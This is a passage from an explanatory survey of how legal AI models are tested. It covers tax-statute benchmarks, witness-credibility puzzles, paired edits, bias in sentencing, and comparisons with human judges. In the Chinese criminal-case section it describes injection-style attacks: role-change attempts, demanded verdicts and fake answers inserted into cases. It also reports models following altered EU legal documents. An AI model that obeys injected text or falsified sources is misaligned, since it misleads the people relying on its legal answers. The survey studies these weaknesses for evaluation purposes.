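2. Use expert knowledge of the rule to design dedicated test sets for selected conditions.
3. Evaluate the model's performance on those sets, including its outputs when the condition is false.

The method does not specify how to construct the sets, and it can only examine conditions that an expert has thought to select.

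### Important facts, wrongly combined

SHAP and LIME, two common attribution tools explained in a later section, estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both to networks trained on the welfare benefit. They already knew which conditions these networks had failed to learn.

SHAP revealed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims. The claimant's sex and the type of patient were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant facts.

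With 50,000 ordinary claims, SHAP gave high scores to distance and patient type, as it should for a network that has learned the condition. The LIME results that the researchers checked agreed. Yet the network got only 64% on the distance test, because it used both facts but combined them incorrectly. The rule requires a short distance for in-patients and a long one for outpatients. A list of influential features does not show whether the network made that distinction, so a good attribution result cannot replace a dedicated test.

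### Tax questions with computable answers

The Dutch networks were tiny and learned from a sample of cases, so a language model given the rule as text might not share their failure on imputability. Testers can still give a language model a rule and compute the correct outcome independently.

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the SARA dataset in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases about taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model must say whether a statement follows from the statute and the facts, and in the other 100 it must calculate the tax. The researchers translated every statute and case into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the Prolog version gets every answer right. They also edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, according to Jurayj,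 Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*.

Early models did badly. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) reports that BERT barely improved on always giving the most common answer. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 tax calculations because GPT-3 handled the large numbers in them poorly.

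Recent models do much better, but SARA has been public since 2020 and they may have memorised it. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from a list that also contained reworded versions. After correction for guessing and for a preference for certain answer positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. Recognising the original wording suggests that a model saw the case in training but doesn't prove it, since the model might instead be able to tell human writing from a language model's rewording.

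Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed numbers in the statutes, the cases or both, and used Prolog to compute the new answers. A model that relies on remembered answers, or on the real tax code instead of the altered statute, should make mistakes.

They compared two ways of using each model. In the direct method, the model reads the statutes and the case and answers the question. In the translation method, the model only converts the case into Prolog facts, and a Prolog program applies rules that people wrote. The following accuracy figures are percentages averaged over the twelve models they tested.

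| Task | Method | Original | Cases changed | Statutes changed | Both changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True or false, with calculation | Direct | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| True or false, with calculation | Translation | 94 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Amount of tax | Direct | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| Amount of tax | Translation | 83 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

When both the cases and the statutes changed, the direct method lost 15 points on the true-or-false questions, while the translation method lost only two. GPT-5, for example, fell from 98% to 73% with the direct method and stayed at 95% with translation. Rewording cases without changing their numbers made almost no difference to either method.

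Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. The true-or-false results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers made the false statements for the changed cases by moving the correct tax up or down by 1% to 5%. A model that applies the right rule but makes a small arithmetic error can easily accept such a statement. The questions about the amount of tax avoid this problem, and the direct method lost only eight points on them on average. Some of that loss may come from harder arithmetic.

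The translation method makes part of the decision easier to inspect. A taxpayer's name or the style of the case can affect which facts the model puts in the translation, but not how the Prolog program applies the statute, because the program can use only those facts. On cases that needed no calculation, such as those about whether someone is a dependent, translation did worse than the direct method. GPT-5 scored 81% with translation and 90% without.

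Translation also lets a system decline a case when the generated program fails a check. Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite results from Jurayj and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 calculated 48% of the taxes correctly and 52% incorrectly with the direct method. With translation and human-written rules, it got 38% right and 1% wrong, and declined the rest. A tax office might prefer that system even though it gets fewer answers right, because a person could handle the cases it declined.

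### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

A fixed dataset like SARA eventually ends up in the training data of new models. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) avoids this by generating new puzzles as needed. The rule is to believe a witness unless another credible witness says that the first is lying. A program picks a pattern of accusations, which alone determines the correct answer, and fills it in from lists of 474 names and 90 statements.

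In the simplest puzzles, the witnesses form a chain in which each one after the first says the previous one is lying. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and Carol says Bob is lying. Nobody contradicts Carol, so Bob is not believable and Alice is. The first witness is believable whenever the number of witnesses is odd.

Other puzzles have several chains that lead back to the first witness. Suppose Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice of lying, and Dan accuses Charlie. Dan's accusation defeats Charlie's, but nobody contradicts Bob, so Alice is not believable. GPT-4o got this puzzle wrong. Its explanation followed Alice, Charlie and Dan but left Bob out of the final step. It gave the right answer when the researchers listed the witnesses in reverse order, although the order doesn't matter under the rule.

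The researchers generated 2,540 branching puzzles with up to 15 witnesses. The right answer was "no" in about 91% of them, so always answering "no" would have scored about 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models that attempted the full set, scored 87%, and GPT-4o scored 52%. GPT-4o accepted the first witness's testimony in about 95% of the puzzles where it should have, but also in about half of those where it shouldn't have. As with imputability, the overall score is hard to interpret unless cases are separated by their correct outcome.

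The models also gave different answers to puzzles with the same pattern but different names and statements. Steging and colleagues suggest that some names or statements may trigger errors, but the models' answers also vary at random, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do far better. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, already solved all 75 chain puzzles it was given. On 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gotten wrong, it made 22 mistakes, each time accepting testimony from a witness it should have rejected. If a new model solves every puzzle, testers can generate longer ones.

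### Right answers without the rule

Some of o1-preview's answers included the observation that the solution to a chain puzzle depends on whether the number of witnesses is odd or even. A model can therefore solve every chain by counting witnesses, without working out who discredits whom. Counting fails on branching puzzles. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice and nobody accuses either of them, Alice is not believable, although she would be in a chain of three witnesses. Branching puzzles distinguish counting from the intended rule, but some other procedure might still give the same answers as the rule on every puzzle in the test.

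Testers can check all 1,024 combinations of the ten features in the Dutch tort rule. A table that stores the answer for each combination would pass without applying any rule. This hardly matters if those features are the only inputs, because the table always gives the lawful outcome. It matters much more for a language model, because the case files it reads can differ in many other ways, including in cues that the generated cases never vary.

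The method also needs a rule whose conditions someone can state completely, such as a tax threshold or an age limit. The next section describes a similar test in which a solver checks edited cases under criminal statutes. Open-textured terms cause the same trouble as "good character" did in the British Nationality Act program. In the Dutch formula, for example, someone must decide before the test begins whether an act is imputable by common opinion, although that may be the question in dispute in a real lawsuit.

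## Changing one fact and watching the answer

A tester who cannot state every condition of a rule may still know whether one detail matters. Nobody can list everything that bears on reasonable care, for example, but lawyers agree that a driver's surname is irrelevant. In *paired testing*, the tester changes one detail of a case, gives the model both versions and compares the answers. If they differ, the tester asks whether the law justifies the difference. Volokh's test for prejudice uses this method, changing a witness's demographic details.

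Changing one fact and checking whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence of a model's grounds than accuracy does. If the answer changed because a surname changed, the surname was one of the grounds. It is hard to make sure that the edit changed nothing else and that the answer would have stayed the same without it.

### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

Researchers call the correct answer to a test case its "label." An edit to the case is *label-preserving* if the legal outcome should stay the same and *label-changing* if it should change. Lawyers can disagree about which kind an edit is, just as they disagree about which facts matter.

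Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, measure a model's response to each kind separately. *Invariance* is the share of label-preserving changes after which the answer stays the same. *Change alignment*, as their main text defines it, is the share of label-changing changes after which the answer differs. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to case *x*, and τ(*x*) is the edited case, then

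Inv(*f*) = average of 1{*f*(τ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)} over label-preserving changes

Align(*f*) = average of 1{*f*(τ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)} over label-changing changes

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

In the benefits office example, a label-preserving change could add or remove the word "reminder", and a label-changing one could move the filing date across the deadline. Five imaginary models would score as follows.

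| Model | Invariance | Change alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses every claim | 100% | 0% |
| Looks for "reminder" | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the date and refuses late claims | 100% | 100% |
| Reads the date and refuses timely claims | 100% | 100% |

A model that rejects every claim will never change its answer when a legally irrelevant fact is changed, so this invariance alone is no evidence that a model relies on legally relevant facts. Testing only edits that change the correct answer has the opposite weakness, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would score well.

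The last model applies the law backwards and still gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues correctly say that the new answer should match the new correct outcome, but this formula only checks that the answer changed. If an edit should raise a sentence from 36 months to 48 and the model lowers it to 24, the formula counts that as a success.

### Asking the same question twice

A model can give different answers to the same text. The program that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the program should always pick the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

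Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that models often give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 decisions in which US federal appeals judges had split over who should win. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the parties' names. They then asked three models each question 20 times at temperature 0, and called a model unstable on a question if it did not name the same winner every time.

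| Model | Unstable questions out of 500 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, which runs only at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14. The companies do not publish enough detail to establish the cause, but the researchers suggest that computers may add rounded numbers in a different order each time, or that different servers may handle the calls.

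A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument. A lawyer who read only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next run might favour the other party.

These figures probably overstate the instability of current models on routine questions, because the models tested are old and the questions are hard by design. A paired test also requires a different figure, the probability that two runs disagree. If a model names one party in 14 out of 20 runs and the other in 6, two new runs will disagree with a probability of about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the split is 19 to 1, the probability is 9.5%. Two runs of GPT-4o would therefore disagree on between about 4% of the 500 questions (if every unstable question split 19 to 1)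 and 21.5% (if every one split evenly).

Some answers flip even when the text stays the same, so a tester has to subtract this noise from the result of a paired test. Suppose a model answers 200 cases, and 24 answers (12%) flip after the tester changes the defendant's name. The tester then runs the original text twice, and 18 answers (9%) flip. The excess is six cases, or 3 percentage points, so the name change accounts for far fewer than 24 flips.

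Subtracting the random flip rate from the observed rate slightly understates the effect, because a random flip sometimes cancels a real one. With two possible answers, if changing the name flips a share *e* of answers and chance independently flips a share *n*, the observed share of flips is *e* + *n* − 2*en*. If *n* is 0.09 and the observed share is 0.12, *e* is about 3.7%.

With 200 cases, this small excess could be luck. If the two comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The tester would need roughly 800 cases to distinguish an excess of 3 points from chance.

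The direction of the flips can be more informative than their number. Random flips should help defendants about as often as they hurt them. If 20 of the 24 flips went against defendants with the new name, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin tossed 24 times has less than a one in a thousand chance of landing heads at least 20 times.

### Nine kinds of edit in Chinese criminal cases

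Chen and colleagues sort their edits by the part of the legal reasoning that each one targets.

| Target | Examples | Should the outcome change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matters outside the law | Defendant's gender or wealth, level of court | No |
| Wording | Paraphrases, facts in a different order | No |
| Governing rule | A similar but inapplicable statute, invented authority | No |
| Extraction of the facts | Immaterial additions, equivalent descriptions | No |
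| Final conclusion | Irrelevant opinions, emotional framing, pressure to reach a verdict | No |
| Elements of the offence | Amount taken, severity of harm, role in the crime | Yes |
| Mental state | Intent instead of negligence | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, surrender, repeat offending | Yes |
| Boundary between similar offences | Theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | Yes |

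The label-changing tests use 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, averaging 135 Chinese characters and 1.65 applicable statutes. Each pair has a base case and an edited case. Its record includes the edits, whether the applicable statutes should change, and the correct statutes before and after. The model must name the applicable statutes.

Another test of invariance added adversarial text to a case without changing its facts. The additions included citations to invented authority, demands for a particular verdict, attempts to give the model a new role, and text formatted like a finished answer.

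All four methods in the table use GPT-5.2. Two add worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, and the last is LexGuard, which Chen and colleagues built around a logic solver.

| Method | Change alignment | Statutes exactly right after the edit | Invariance under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.057 |
| With reasoning instructions | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.040 |
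| With worked examples | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.074 |
| LexGuard | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.260 |

The appendix, unlike the main text, defines change alignment as the average score on label-changing edits, where the researchers score each answer against the correct statutes for the edited case. The 0.743 therefore probably measures how well GPT-5.2's statutes matched the new correct ones, not how often its answer changed. This is a better measure because it would penalise a model that applies the law backwards.

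The alignment score may also give credit to a model that ignored the edit. In one bribery case, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to the police. The only new statute is article 67, on surrender and confession, which is in the general part of the criminal code. The paper's overall score averages the results for the general and specific parts. If alignment is averaged the same way, a model that named only the correct bribery statute before and after the edits would get nothing for the general part, full marks for the specific part and half marks overall.

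The very low invariance of 0.057 is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues took the attacked cases from two collections of real judgments, which average between four and six applicable statutes per case or suspect. If exact agreement is required, dropping a single statute counts as a changed answer. The measure also does not subtract changes that would occur if the unaltered case were simply rerun. The gap between the systems looks smaller when measured by the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the attack, which was 56% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for LexGuard.

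The appendix does not fully support those figures either. LexGuard reportedly answered correctly both before and after the attack in 15.7% of cases, but its accuracy under attack never exceeds 5.7% in the appendix's breakdown by attack type. Each type covers only 30 to 38 pairs, of which LexGuard answered about two to four correctly before the attack. LexGuard's advantage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

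### How LexGuard uses a solver

LexGuard separates proposing an answer from checking it, much like the systems that translate tax cases into Prolog. It works in four steps:

1. Language models help translate the statutes into formal conditions, such as the type of conduct, the mental state and the amount involved. Automatic checks look for contradictory rules and test them on known cases.
2. One copy of the model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts from the case and proposes statutes.
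3. A solver called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions of each statute and discards those that fail. If the two sides' facts conflict, the system extracts them again.
4. The solver derives the permitted range of punishment, and a language model writes the explanation.

In an example from the paper, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver checks the penalty rules from most to least severe. The first requires a large quantity or a severe circumstance, the second at least ten grams, and the third a small quantity with a serious circumstance. None of these applies, so the solver reaches the last rule, which allows up to three years in prison.

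As with the Prolog translations, details such as gender or wealth can affect the extracted facts but not how the solver applies the statutes to them. Errors in the extracted facts can still lead the solver to the wrong statutes, as in the drug case. According to the case text, police arrested the man, who had a history of administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. In the extracted facts, he instead turned himself in and had previous convictions. The solver then approved the statutes on voluntary surrender and repeat offenders, because both fit the extracted facts.

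LexGuard makes about ten calls to a language model per case, which takes 107 seconds and costs eight US cents. It covers only written statutes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot yet handle case law or open-textured rules.

### Wealth, gender and the level of the court

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested many more personal and procedural details. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 attributes with 161 possible values. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as gender, wealth and household registration. Others describe the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast. They substituted each value into each judgment, which gave 177,100 versions. Sixteen models read versions from this set and recommended prison sentences.

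Hu and colleagues report three measures. *Inconsistency* is the share of judgments in which changing an attribute changes the sentence. *Bias* is a systematic shift in one direction. *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model recommends 100 for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because both errors are 50 months.

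To measure bias, they fitted this equation for each model and attribute:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × (new value) + (effect of the judgment) + error

The effect of the judgment accounts for everything that stays the same across versions of a case. The coefficient α measures the average change in the sentence when the attribute takes the new value, so an α of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

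There are 96 such comparisons per model, so about ten would pass a 10% significance test by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many significant results as they found. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but the values of an attribute are all compared with the same reference value, so it may somewhat overstate the evidence.

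At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models tested showed significant overall bias, and 14 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one. Models generally treated women more leniently where gender mattered, and tended to give rural defendants longer sentences where household registration mattered. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts. The level of the court was among the attributes with the most bias, perhaps because higher courts usually hear more serious cases.

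The results on bias are stronger than those on inconsistency. Hu and colleagues give the average inconsistency as over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next, and neither figure is adjusted for the changes that would occur on a rerun. Random changes matter less for bias because they tend to cancel out. But they can also hide a bias, and models with more inconsistency did show fewer significant biases.

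More accurate models tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the habits of real courts. But none was very accurate. On average, their recommendations were about 65 months away from the real sentence. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did no extended reasoning, although DeepSeek's reasoning model did not do significantly better.

### Misleading statutes and opinions

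In *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tested whether misleading legal information changes a model's choice of criminal charge. They used 19,129 cases from two Chinese datasets. Each question offered the correct charge and three similar ones, which they selected with help from ten law graduate students.

The edits follow the steps of a legal syllogism, in which a rule and a fact lead to a conclusion. The researchers disturbed the rule by inserting the statute for a wrong charge or mentioning that charge in the question. They disturbed the facts by replacing words with synonyms, adding elements of a similar crime, or describing the weather. They disturbed the conclusion by adding that the defendant had committed a similar crime before, or that a pupil, layperson, law student, lawyer or judge thought the wrong charge was correct.

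Hu and colleagues measured the proportional fall in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 1 − 60/80 = 25%. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 and a Chinese legal model called Farui, were not robust, and edits aimed at the conclusion had a substantial effect. Misleading text lowered accuracy least when it was in the middle of the prompt. Retrieved statutes, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step helped but did not solve the problem.

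The change in accuracy can understate how many answers an edit changed. If an edit turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers changed. Comparing the model's answers on each case before and after the edit avoids this.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with false versions of the law. They generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing or correcting it. Guessing would score 25%. The models answered with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents containing misleading changes to dates, scope or the relationship between provisions. The instructions allowed the models to disregard documents that looked misleading.

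| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The first three models scored below chance when given altered documents, so they were evidently following the false text. The models that made the best use of correct documents were also the most easily misled. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may rationalise whatever text they receive.

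They also argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine, but their results are mixed. On medical questions with altered documents, GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8%, but Gemini scored 18.8% and the smaller Qwen and Llama models scored below 20%.

### Exam format, typos and scenery

Some edits change only the presentation of a question. Molfetta and colleagues tried several such edits on law questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The table shows average accuracy over the benchmark's three law subjects.

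| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 87.3% | 77.6% |
| Options labelled with Roman numerals | 88.5% | 71.3% |
| Options without labels | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Correct option always last | 88.0% | 80.6% |
| Correct option replaced by "None of the provided options is correct" | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| Options without the question | 65.4% | 59.8% |

Relabeling or reordering the answer options doesn't change which answer is correct. These changes made little difference to Gemini, but GPT-OSS lost about six points when the options had Roman numerals. The models ran at temperature 1, so part of such a difference may be noise.

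Replacing the correct option is a label-changing edit, because "none" becomes the right answer. Both models did worse on this version than when they saw only the options, without the question. They may have been choosing the most plausible option instead of checking whether any was right. On medical questions, though, both did better on the "none" version than with only the options.

People without lawyers are likely to write messier questions than those on an exam. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks overestimate how well models would serve these people, because experts have already selected and arranged the facts in the benchmark questions. In the United States, 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 involved at least one party without a lawyer.

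Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam and added a typo every two, three or four words. In other versions, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question. They chose scenery because it was clearly irrelevant to the questions.

Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed, but more typos did not always lower accuracy further. All three were small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini). On 100 questions, an accuracy of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a change in ranking may mean very little. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point, not as definitive evidence.

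### Contracts with a planted flaw

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) made label-changing edits to contracts and asked models to find the flaw. They produced more than 7,500 altered contracts from two existing collections, CUAD and ContractNLI. The edits fall into ten categories, which cover conflicts with a statute and conflicts between parts of the same contract. For example, an editor could change a 30-day notice period to 60 days in one clause but leave it at 30 in another.

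A contradiction within a contract can be identified without outside law, but a conflict with a statute exists only if that statute governs the contract. The researchers therefore had a system retrieve statutes and related legal material for each edit, and experts checked the results. The models often missed subtle flaws and had even more trouble explaining why a flaw mattered legally.

This task tests whether a model responds to relevant changes. Like any test in which every edit changes the correct label, it also needs unaltered contracts for comparison, because a model that reports a flaw in every contract would find all the planted ones.

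### Edits that alter more than intended

An edit meant to be harmless can still change the legal question. In J&H, one supposedly irrelevant sentence describes a dark night as a perfect time for murder. If the choice is between homicide and injury, a reader could take it as a hint about the defendant's intent. Adding elements of a similar crime is even riskier, because the edited facts may then support the other charge. Hu and colleagues had legal experts prepare such edits to avoid this problem.

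Whether an edit should change the answer also depends on the question. The J&H study treats a previous crime as irrelevant, which is reasonable when the model only has to choose the charge. But Chinese law punishes some repeat offenders more severely, so Chen and colleagues list repeat offending among the changes that should matter. The fairness study left out certain crimes for similar reasons. For instance, a defendant's occupation can be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

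A model that follows altered text can pass one test and fail another. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in tax statutes and counted answers as right only if they followed the altered text, whereas Molfetta and colleagues altered EU documents and counted answers that followed them as wrong. The instructions differed, but a model often has no way to know that a date in an official-looking document is false. A low score on the altered EU documents therefore shows that a model relies on the text it is given, which is dangerous if a search tool returns bad sources but useful if the user supplies a new law.

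Some tests also change several facts at once. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of LexGuard, 55% of the cases with a "noise" edit also had a change in the correct statutes. A noise edit alone cannot change which statutes are correct, so those cases must have contained another edit. If the model's answer changes, the tester cannot tell which edit caused it.

Lawyers can review edits before the test, although the JUDGEBERT annotators rarely agreed on whether a rewording kept the legal meaning. Testers can also add a control edit. If the main edit replaces a defendant's surname with one common in a minority group, the control replaces it with another surname from the original group. If 12% of answers flip after the first replacement and 11% after the second, most of the effect comes from changing the name at all, or from noise, rather than from the group the name suggests.

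Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that affect the answer only in combination, so some experiments in the next section vary sympathy for a party and the governing precedent together.

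## Experiments first run on human judges

The realists object that a machine should not have to pass a test people fail. That objection is hard to assess without knowing how people do on the same test, so several researchers have given models cases that real judges had already decided in controlled experiments. The models often followed the law more closely than the judges did, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes the models better at judging.

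### A war crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly edited appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The judges did not know the tribunal's law beforehand but could look it up, and the briefs dealt with one easily understood legal question.

The researchers made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic through details that have no legal weight, and they supplied a precedent that either helped or hurt him. This 2 × 2 design produced four versions of the case, and each judge decided only one.

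| | Precedent for the defendant | Precedent against him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic defendant | *a* | *b* |
| Unsympathetic defendant | *c* | *d* |

If the letters stand for the share of judges who upheld the trial court's decision against him in each version, then

effect of sympathy = (*c* + *d*)/2 − (*a* + *b*)/2

effect of precedent = (*b* + *d*)/2 − (*a* + *c*)/2

Every judge contributes to both comparisons. The design can also detect a combined effect. If judges follow precedent only when they dislike the defendant, *d* − *c* will be large and *b* − *a* will be close to zero.

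The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors surveyed about the experiment had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. This supports the realists' claim that opinions often leave out the real grounds for a decision, but only for the judges as a group. Each judge saw only one defendant, so nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently for the other.

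With 31 judges, each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16. The 95% margin of error for a difference between such groups can be as large as 35 percentage points. The sympathy effect is large enough to detect, but a precedent effect of 20 or 30 points could easily have gone undetected. Spamann and Klöhn also chose a weak precedent, so the judges may have had good reason to give it little weight.

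A larger experiment makes it less likely that a strong effect of precedent went undetected because the sample was small. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including Brazil, China, France and the United States. They again varied how sympathetic the defendant was, and used three precedents, one of which strongly favoured him. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable.

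### GPT-4o and the law students

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the 2 × 2 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules and precedents regardless of whether the result is fair. They tried several prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked.

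GPT-4o's pattern resembled that of law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who had decided the same case. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's characteristics. They also differed from the judges in how they consulted the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote.

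If sympathy is a spurious cue in this appeal, GPT-4o did better than the judges at ignoring it. Its strong response to the precedent is harder to grade. A precedent can be legally relevant and still deserve little weight, and a model that treats a weak precedent as binding makes a legal mistake. The experiment has no standard for how much weight the precedent deserved, so it can show that GPT-4o relied on a relevant fact but not that it gave that fact the right weight.

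### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

A later experiment used a legal question with a known correct answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which determined whether the injured person's damages were capped.

Half of the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which follows a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. When both parties live in the same state, that standard generally points to the law of their home state. The researchers also switched the two states and varied which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). Leaving sympathy aside, the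 legally correct answers were:

| Court | Accident | Both parties' home | Law that should apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. Many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, so the sympathy effect from the war crimes appeal did not appear in an ordinary accident case.

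Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. According to press accounts of the paper, GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

Guessing would produce a score close to the judges' 52%, but so would either of two consistent habits. A judge who always picks the state without a cap is right in two of the four rows above, as is one who always applies the law of the place of the accident. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report signs of both habits. The judges leaned towards the injured party, and many who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard decided as if the older place-of-accident rule applied. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from the apparent answer under a standard may be exercising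 discretion rather than making a mistake.

GPT-5's perfect score is better evidence of what it based its decisions on than a perfect score on ordinary cases would be, because no single fact in the table determines the answer. A model that uses only the court, only the place of the accident or only the parties' home is right half the time. To get every version right, it has to combine the court with the location, much as the networks in Bench-Capon's experiment had to combine distance with the type of patient. The result doesn't show whether cues that the researchers kept the same in every version, such as the order of the briefs, affected its decisions.

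### Parole decisions and meal breaks

The best-known evidence that irrelevant circumstances sway judges comes from an observational study of real decisions. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that judges tire as they make decisions and default to refusing requests.

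Danziger and colleagues' conclusion depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the process and found that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted in new analyses. They had controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether doing so made the decline smaller.

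Glöckner showed that a perfectly rational judge could produce a similar curve. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose the judge has five minutes left before lunch and does not start a case that looks too long. In Glöckner's example, 12% of the favourable cases would fit into that time and 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, the favourable share of the cases that fit is

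0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The judge decides each case on its merits but refuses most of those decided just before lunch. The longer cases, which more often end in favourable rulings, come after the break and raise the share of favourable rulings then.

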